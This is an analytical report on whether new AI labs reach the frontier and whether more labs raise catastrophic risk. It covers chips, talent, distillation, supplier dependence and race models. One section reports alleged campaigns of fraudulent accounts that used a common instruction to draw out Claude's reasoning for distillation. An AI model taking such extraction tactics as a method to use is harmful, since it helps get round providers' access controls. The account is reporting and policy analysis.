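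The broadest count, by contrast, understates how often new labs succeed. It treats all 29 neolabs as failures, although most have had little time and some are not trying to build a leading language model. One way to correct for age is to compare labs at the same age. Of the eleven labs in the first table that are at least two years old, three (Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek) had come within six months of the frontier by about two years after their founding. Of the nine that are at least three years old, five had done so by about three years. SSI and Reflection had not done so by the two-year mark and are not yet three years old.

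Missing scores add more uncertainty. Cohere, Inflection and Adept count as failures here only because Epoch AI's list has no scores for them. If one of them had an untested model within six months of the frontier, the rate for the older labs would rise from six of nine to seven of nine. A slightly looser threshold would also add Z.ai to the successes, because its GLM-5.1 missed the six-month limit by only 0.2 points.

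The intervals are probably too narrow, because the labs' chances were not independent. Four of the five successful labs founded since 2021 started in 2023. Neither of the two labs founded in 2022 succeeded, and none of the three founded in 2024 or 2025 has yet. The record may therefore reflect how favourable 2023 was more than how new labs do in general.

FutureSearch forecasts much slower progress for new labs than the successful labs made. Its median dates for a frontier model are almost seven years after founding for SSI and Thinking Machines, and more than seven and a half for Reflection. The five successful labs took no more than about three years to come within six months of the frontier. Part of the difference is that FutureSearch uses a stricter test, a top-five model, and includes the chance that a lab never gets there, which the historical times leave out. But Anthropic, Mistral,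 DeepSeek and xAI all had a top-five model within about two and a half years. FutureSearch's dates are therefore plausible only if catching up has become much harder since 2023, or if most new labs are more like the forgotten ones than like these four.

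## What helps a new lab catch up and what stops it

A new lab needs chips, people who have trained large models before, good methods and enough money to keep going, as Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI did. It can also learn from other companies' models. Several labs with very different strengths have found that having plenty of one input only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

### Chips: xAI, DeepSeek and Meta

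xAI came closest to buying its way to the frontier. It raised about $12 billion in 2024 and built Colossus, a computing cluster in Memphis. By the company's account, it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running within 122 days and doubled that number in another 92. More chips let a lab train a larger model, but they also let it run more experiments at once and repeat a failed run without losing months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Money was not xAI's only advantage, since its founders had worked at labs such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

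DeepSeek had far fewer advanced chips because US export controls kept Nvidia's best products out of China. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed with slower connections between chips to comply with those controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), less than a hundredth of Grok 3's total.

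DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model that scores higher than Grok 3 on the ECI. The comparison favors DeepSeek because the version of Grok 3 that xAI sold to outside developers did not reason at length before answering. Still, it suggests that a new training method can, for a while, make up for a hundredfold difference in computing power. By the time xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it had the training method as well as the chips.

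Meta fell behind despite having money and chips. It spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg planned to end that year with more than 1.3 million AI chips. Llama 4 still disappointed. Meta had been losing researchers. Business Insider counted in May 2025 that 11 of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left, several of them for Mistral. Meta did better after it hired a new team that summer. It already had the chips, so its recovery is some of the best evidence that people matter, although Meta also raised its spending.

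| Developer | Main strengths | Main shortage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2024–25 | Money, chips, experienced founders | Paying customers | Half a month behind the best released model, July 2025 |
| DeepSeek, 2024–25 | Efficient methods, a hedge fund's money | Advanced chips | 2.4 months behind the best released model, January 2025 |
| Meta, 2025 | Money, chips, billions of users | Senior researchers | 19.5 months behind the trend by February 2026 |
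| Thinking Machines, 2025–26 | Experienced founders | Chips on its rivals' scale | Almost ten months behind the frontier, July 2026 |

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's published cost for V3 made catching up look much cheaper than it is. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives about $5.6 million. It said this covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. DeepSeek has not confirmed that estimate, but both figures could be right, since SemiAnalysis was estimating the price of the whole fleet rather than the rent for a single project.

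Press reports often compare the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 with the more than $100 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-4. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* is one example. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run alone cost $40 million. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If efficiency had improved threefold a year in the meantime, a $40 million run would have cost about $5.9 million by then. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than this trend, but its low cost was still roughly in line with it. A newcomer with only $5.6 million could not have done the same, because it would have had to get every decision right the first time.

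### People and published methods

Experienced people know which experiments have already failed elsewhere, which helps a new lab avoid repeating them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this kind of knowledge "algorithmic secrets" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). These secrets include a model's design, the sequence of training steps and small practical tricks. Toner points out that a secret may be a single sentence. Researchers often carry them in their heads from one employer to the next.

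Researchers who leave a lab can't take its computing power with them, and they need computing power to discover new techniques. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the organisations with the most computing power. It also finds that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Rich labs can therefore afford both the people and the experiments. A departing researcher's knowledge also goes out of date as the frontier moves.

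Published methods help labs that cannot hire those researchers. DeepSeek described V3's design in detail, and Moonshot used a very similar design for Kimi K2 in July 2025. That saved Moonshot much of the work of finding an efficient architecture. But every lab can read the same paper, including the leaders, who publish little of their own recent work.

Published parameters save even more work, because a lab can continue training someone else's model or use it to generate training data. Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling itself but began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit competitors from training on their models' outputs. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert expects open models to become a more common source of training data, partly because they may be easier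 to modify. However, open models lag the frontier by several months, so a lab that learns only from them starts that far behind.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible answer. A competitor normally can't see those probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word now usually means collecting a stronger model's written answers to many questions and training another model to predict them.

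Companies often distill their own models. Toner cites Google's Gemini Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper than the Gemini models they were distilled from. The disputes are about companies that train a competing model on another company's outputs without permission.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures how much a small model can gain from training on other models' reasoning. It compares versions of Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. One version was trained on questions and final answers alone, and others were trained on reasoning written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

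| Training | School maths problems | Competition maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from a stronger model | 52% to 55% | 12% to 16% |

On the school problems, the teachers' reasoning added about 50 percentage points to the student's score. On the harder problems, it added at most five points beyond training on the answers alone. A tiny student is weak evidence of what a large lab could achieve, but the result fits the view that a student must already be quite capable to benefit from difficult material. The student also learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full version, so hiding a model's full reasoning from customers gives some protection against copying.

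### What US labs alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April that OpenAI had sent it a memo in February accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of similar methods.

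Anthropic then made larger allegations. In a June letter to two senators, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. In a September report, it raised Alibaba's total to more than 151 million and described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them. The figures cover periods of very different lengths, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

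| Lab | Alleged exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it could tie the Alibaba traffic to a single effort because more than 3,500 accounts used the same instruction to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Some of the requests contained private company code and working passwords, according to 聯合早報's *Anthropic指中國AI公司蒸餾攻擊 敏感資料也送交 北京反駁報告*.

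Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core" of those companies' development strategy.

The replies came mainly from the Chinese government. Its embassy had already called a similar White House claim "pure slander" in April, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September the Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and accused Washington of politicising a normal industry technique and applying double standards, in a statement carried by Now財經台's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said she did not know the details. Alibaba had not answered the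 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted a former head of SenseTime's research institute accusing Anthropic of kicking away the ladder.

None of these replies addresses the account records. But the published reading of those logs is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it has asked Congress to penalise the labs. The charge of double standards is also partly fair, since music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic argues that this training is fair use.

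### How much distillation helps

The number of exchanges shows how hard a lab tried but doesn't measure how much it gained. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens. That is about 1% of the text Z.ai used to pre-train GLM-5, but a very large set of worked examples for post-training.

Most specialists would not go as far as the US agencies, which claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese labs distil American models, but thinks this is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but it can't copy a whole model. The researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks it is most useful for getting a model started on reasoning, and that Chinese labs would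 lose little if they had to stop. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that stopping would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the White House memo of April 2026 described distilled models as comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks at a lower cost. The memo did not claim that they equal the originals.

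Distillation helps a follower match a leader more than pass it, because the follower must wait for the leader to release a model before it can collect the model's answers and train on them. It cannot learn from models the leader keeps in-house. A follower can still beat the leader's model in some areas, for example by combining the strengths of several labs' models or by adding its own reinforcement learning. But that extra ability comes from the follower's own research and computing, which distillation was supposed to save.

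The next few releases of Chinese models may provide better evidence. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, EconoTimes reported. If the US agencies are right and other labs' defences work as well, Chinese models should fall further behind, whereas Beren's view implies that the lag should barely change.

### Customers and revenue

Customers pay for a lab's research and help it improve its models and borrow money, but they don't give it a better training method. For example, Meta could offer Llama 4 to billions of people, but that did not make the model stronger.

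A lab with a patient backer can also go without customers for a time, as DeepSeek did and SSI has chosen to do. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for adapting models, which brings in business before the lab has a model near the frontier. Reflection is seeking buyers who want to run and inspect a model themselves. CNBC's *SpaceX signs compute deal with open-source AI startup Reflection* describes Reflection's work with the US Department of Energy and the Pentagon, and says that interest in open models grew after Anthropic cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models. Such sales can keep a lab in business, but they may also lead its staff to focus on what customers want now.

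### A few suppliers behind many labs

The new labs' largest computing deals lead back to the same companies.

| Lab | Computing | Investment by chip or cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | At least 1 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from early 2027; Google's cloud | Nvidia, amount undisclosed |
| SSI | Vera Rubin systems; Google's own chips under a 2025 deal | Nvidia, reportedly $5 billion; Alphabet |
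| Reflection AI | Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2, for $150 million a month | Nvidia, $800 million in one round |
| Ineffable Intelligence | A large Nvidia cluster on Google's cloud | Nvidia and Google |
| Discovery Loop | Google's cloud | Google |

Nvidia and Google each supply at least four of these five labs, counting the Nvidia chips that SpaceX rents out. Thinking Machines has promised to use a gigawatt, an amount only the largest labs have approached, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Thinking Machines has raised a little over $2 billion, so someone else will have to build most of that capacity and rent it to the lab. FutureSearch estimates that the lab will have between 0.15 and 1.8 GW of computing at the end of 2028, so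 it may still be well short of a gigawatt by then.

SSI's deal depends heavily on Nvidia's confidence in research that outsiders have not seen. When Nvidia (2026) announced the investment in July, Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up and that a large Nvidia computer would make this possible. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* attributes the $5 billion figure to Bloomberg. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in 2025 that SSI had arranged to use Google's chips, so SSI has some experience with a second supplier.

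Reflection's lease is the least secure of the three. It runs from July 2026 to the end of 2029 and would cost $6.3 billion over the full term, but CNBC reports that either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. If neither side can give notice during those three months, Reflection is committed to about six months' rent, or $900 million. The short notice protects Reflection if it runs out of money, but it also means SpaceX could take back the chips in about the time one large training run takes.

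SpaceX might have reasons to do so, because it competes with Reflection through Grok and has much bigger customers. The Tech Portal's *SpaceX signs $6.3Bn AI compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's payments at about $1.25 billion a month and Google's at $920 million, so Reflection accounts for about 6% of the total. 杨's *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议* reports similar exit terms in Anthropic's and Google's contracts, but those two companies also have other large sources of computing.

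Constantin (2026) points out in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Nvidia is on both sides of Reflection's deal, because SpaceX buys its chips from Nvidia. If Nvidia cut back its investments, several labs could lose money and access to chips at once, so counting labs overstates how independent their chances of survival are. This dependence also makes suppliers a possible point of control for safety rules.

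### Losing people

xAI had lost at least half of its twelve founders by February 2026. Two of them, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced their departures within about a day of each other. It still recovered by August, when it could draw on SpaceX's money and chips. A lab with such resources can replace even senior people.

Thinking Machines is more exposed to departures. Less than an hour after Murati said the lab had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its technology chief, OpenAI announced that he and Luke Metz were returning. Thinking Machines has still grown from about 30 employees to 120 in a year, and a source close to the company told Axios that it was hiring more people from top labs than it was losing to rivals. Headcount is weak evidence that the new staff can replace the people who led the work.

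Local law affects how quickly people can move between labs. California has refused to enforce almost all non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century, so an OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can resign and immediately join or found a rival. The main exception covers people who sell a business. Former employees still may not take trade secrets with them. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips.

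British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some departing staff in Britain to clauses of up to a year, while still paying them. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not legislate, and in November 2025 it consulted again on options including a ban.

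British rules probably delay new labs more than they prevent them. A year's wait is twice the lag that the six-month test allows, and investors might lose interest in that time. Even so, DeepMind, which is based in London, has produced more neolab founders than any other company, though many of its researchers work in California.

California's rule helps new labs recruit, but it also leaves them exposed when a richer company wants their staff, as Thinking Machines has found.

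### When a larger company takes the team

Three deals in 2024 showed how a large company can absorb a lab without formally buying it. In March, Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license Inflection's models. In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and part of his team. In August, Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with some of the company's researchers, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

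Character.AI, Inflection and Adept all survived as companies, but none remained a serious contender for the frontier. Character.AI stopped trying to build its own leading models, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus much of its attention on raising money. Fundraising becomes a bigger problem with each generation of models, and a lab that can't raise or earn enough to build the next one has to find a buyer.

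These deals can also be faster than ordinary takeovers, because competition authorities may review a takeover before it closes. Regulators have begun to check whether these deals are mergers in practice. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, but it cleared the deal because it did not expect competition to suffer much.

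The effect of such exits on the number of labs depends on how long labs stay independent. If labs start at a steady rate, then in the long run

independent labs = new labs per year × average years of independence

The Economist counted 29 neolabs in two years, or about 14.5 a year. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI each lasted roughly two to three years before their deals. If new labs kept forming at the same rate and stayed independent for an average of two and a half years, the number of independent neolabs would level off at about 36. With an average of five years, it would level off at about 73. In either case, most would never come near the frontier.

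The total number of developers may fall by less, since the buyers sometimes become developers themselves. In August 2025, Suleyman's group at Microsoft released a language model it had trained without OpenAI. But that model belongs to one of the world's largest companies, and Inflection no longer competes with it.

Exits also tend to remove the labs with the best chance of catching up, because large companies pay most for the strongest teams. A lab that turns down an offer may still lose people. CNBC reported that Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, and his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta that summer.

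## Whether more labs mean more risk

An extra lab can make AI development more dangerous by pushing its competitors to hurry or by releasing something harmful itself. It can also make development safer, for instance by finding better safety methods or by making it harder for a few companies to gain too much power.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

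Only the winner's AI matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the team that built the AI, and a disaster is worth 0 to all teams. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who succeeds and has no reason to take risks. At an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

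Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

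The safety level, s, has a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. When s is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves it. A team with many competitors seldom wins, so it loses little by making its own victory more dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. This level is just low enough to deter the second team from cutting its own precautions to overtake.

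The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. When µ is 1, abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the whole range of capability. When µ is 5, capability matters much more. The results illustrate the model and do not estimate real risks.

| µ | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
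| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 17% | 38% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but there are exceptions. For example, if the teams know nothing about capabilities, they all choose complete safety as long as n is at most µ / e, so adding a team within that limit does not increase the danger.

Another exception occurs when µ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1%, because only weak teams take chances and the best of five is less likely to be weak. With ten teams the risk rises to 17%, because competition is so intense that even strong teams cut their precautions.

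The third exception matters most for the neolabs. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader responds only to the team in second place, so a newcomer that ranks third or lower has no effect on safety. Extra teams raise the average risk in this case only because one of them might turn out to be close to the leader.

### What later models change

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a race between two countries in which luck also affects who wins. It varies how much a small lead improves a country's chance of winning, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead helps more.

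This changes one of the best-known results of the original model, that information about rivals can be harmful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that two countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply when they learn they are close. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are very decisive. In one example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once a lead worth a tenth of all possible precautions gives a 65% chance of winning.

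In another version of the race, the loser runs dangerous tests too, which is closer to an industry where several companies release models. Each country then chooses less safety, because the other's carelessness can ruin its success. If both contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9, each chooses 55% as much safety as in the basic version without information.

Being behind does not always make a competitor reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close will use it even while behind, so in this model the shared risk can fall if that laggard catches up.

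*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed over time. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Openness therefore helps in this model, but it usually hurts in the original one, where teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other.

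These later models have only two competitors, so they show how gaps and information affect risk, but not how adding a third or tenth lab would. Two economic models from 2026 vary the number of competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm that dropped out just as hard, so it might as well try to win.

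*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Slowing down gives safety research more time. Under the paper's illustrative numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the direction of the change is informative. The change occurs because, as the number of labs grows, each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to win customers from. Gan assumes that when all labs move at a given speed, the total danger does not depend on how many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others join,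 but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

Experimental evidence on such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers who repeatedly chose between a safe step and a faster, riskier one. The volunteers took more risks after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more when they were behind. But these findings were exploratory, and the data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, and no race had more than two players.

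Competition does not have to reduce safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to drug companies, which compete fiercely but rarely skimp on testing, because regulators require evidence before a drug goes on sale and companies can be liable for harm. AI developers face much weaker pressure from regulation and liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. It also finds little evidence on how well the leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

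### When one developer is enough

In the original race model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But a developer can cause many harms without winning. For example, any developer with a sufficiently dangerous model could publish its parameters, and no other developer could undo that decision.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that more developers can mean more risk even if every developer wants what is best for everyone. Suppose publishing a certain model would do slightly more harm than good, and each developer judges this independently. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is good, the chance that at least one does so is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten. Because any one of them can publish the model, the most optimistic developer decides the outcome for everyone. Armstrong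 (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. A group could decide together, or each member could take into account that others have held back. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists the introduction of rabbits to Australia among its examples of the unilateralist's curse.

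Critics think people apply the unilateralist's curse too widely. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse isn't a problem for every agent. A developer that knows it may be the most optimistic of ten can demand stronger evidence before it acts. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Acting alone can also do good. If most labs wanted to keep a danger quiet, for example, more independent labs would make it more likely that one warned the public.

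The curse concerns mistaken judgements, but accidents add up in the same way. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of making a harmful release, then

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer has a 2% chance of causing the harm, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for five developers, 18% for ten and 33% for twenty. This calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent, that their chances are equal and that all are capable of causing the harm.

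The developers' risks are probably not independent, because labs hire each other's staff, use similar training methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs. The next table keeps each developer's risk at about 2% but varies how much of it comes from a mistake they would all make.

| Developers | Independent errors | Half of each developer's risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
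| 5 | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% | 2% |

Shared errors make it less likely that at least one developer causes harm, but when one does, the others do too. With twenty developers, the expected number of harmful releases is 0.4 in every column. Shared errors are therefore better if the first release does all the damage, as when someone publishes a dangerous model that anyone can copy, but they don't lower the expected total damage if each release adds its own.

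Developers are not equally careful either. Suppose nineteen each have a 1% chance of a harmful release and one has a 21% chance, so the average is still 2%. The chance of at least one harmful release is 35%. Removing the careless developer cuts it to 17%, whereas removing a careful one cuts it by less than one percentage point. Which developers there are therefore matters much more than whether there are nineteen or twenty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

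Most of those projects were probably far from a dangerous capability. If only five of twenty developers can build a model that could do the harm, the risk is 10% rather than 33%. The other fifteen may catch up as training gets cheaper, but they will add little risk if defenders are ready by then or an equivalent model is already public.

### The case for many developers

A world with only two or three developers has dangers of its own. If AI could do most paid work, the companies that controlled it could gain enormous economic and political power. A government that relied on one company for defence or public services would find it hard to punish that company for unsafe conduct, but could switch if there were several comparable suppliers. According to Fudenberg and Koh, some critics of government efforts to slow AI warn that intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

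More developers could also bring more scrutiny. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to find flaws in each other's safety claims. A researcher who objects to an employer's conduct can also speak up more easily if other labs are hiring. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder.

Shared blind spots look much worse if society could survive one failure but not the failure of every major system at once. If five developers each have a 2% chance of failure and their errors are independent, the chance that all five fail is about three in a billion. If half of each developer's risk comes from a common mistake, that chance rises to about 1%. Labs that train and test their models in different ways would be less likely to fail together, and a developer whose model still worked could help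 contain the damage. Someone who fears simultaneous failure therefore has good reason to want labs to differ, even if this makes at least one failure more likely.

Different labs can also try different approaches to safety. If each had an independent 2% chance of finding a method that made advanced AI much safer, twenty labs would have a 33% chance that at least one found it. But such a method helps only if the developers of dangerous models adopt it, while a single lab can release a harmful model on its own.

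The benefit would also have to be large. If five developers each have a 2% chance of a harmful release, adding five more leaves the total risk unchanged only if every developer's chance falls to about 1%. The newcomers' methods and scrutiny would have to halve everyone's risk. This could happen if one of them makes a major discovery, but it is a lot to expect from labs that mostly repeat what the leaders do.

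Competition among the businesses that buy AI may bring some of the same benefits without adding frontier developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells AI access to other businesses. Errors cost those businesses money, so they will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads to more spending on safety. But the analysis covers only less serious errors, and an ordinary customer has little reason to pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

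For today's neolabs, the argument that more labs spread out power is weaker than the argument that more labs try new approaches. A lab far behind the leaders is a poor alternative to them for a government, and many neolabs depend on Nvidia or Google for money and chips. Such a lab could still discover a useful safety method if it can study models capable enough to have the problem it wants to solve.

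### Founding a lab for safety's sake

Anthropic and SSI are the clearest examples of labs whose founders gave safety as a reason to start them. Anthropic's founders have argued that others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a careful lab at the frontier can influence the rest of the industry. SSI's founders said in 2024 that focusing on a single product would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of capabilities.

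*Defection logic in the AI arms race*, an unsigned essay, criticizes labs founded over safety concerns for adding to the competition. OpenAI's founders partly distrusted Google, and Anthropic's distrusted OpenAI. Both groups justified their departures on safety grounds, and both started well-funded competitors. Anthropic has since become one of the companies that set the pace of AI development.

The founders can reply that most of them already worked on frontier models, and that OpenAI might have advanced faster if they had stayed. The new lab's effect on risk depends on how much it changed the total effort and how careful that effort was. The departures could also have made OpenAI less careful, if the people who left were the ones most likely to object to a hasty release.

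Even a safety-focused lab adds to the total risk of an accident unless it makes other labs safer. Suppose five labs each have a 2% chance of a harmful release and a sixth starts with a 1% chance. If nothing else changes, the total risk rises from 9.6% to 10.5%. It returns to 9.6% if the new lab's research and example lead the other five to cut their own risk to 1.8% each. If its arrival instead makes them hurry, even slightly, the total rises above 10.5%.

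Models differ on which response is likely. UChicago News reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, and a public project that put safety first could have the same effect. But a new lab would find it difficult to make its commitment believable if it depends on investors who expect a return or, like SSI, keeps its research secret.

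Gan is less optimistic. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the same limit on all three labs would achieve. The 57% is also slightly above the 53% for two racing labs, so in this model adding even an extremely cautious third lab slightly raises the risk. The result depends on Gan's assumption that each lab accounts for a smaller share of the danger when there are more labs.

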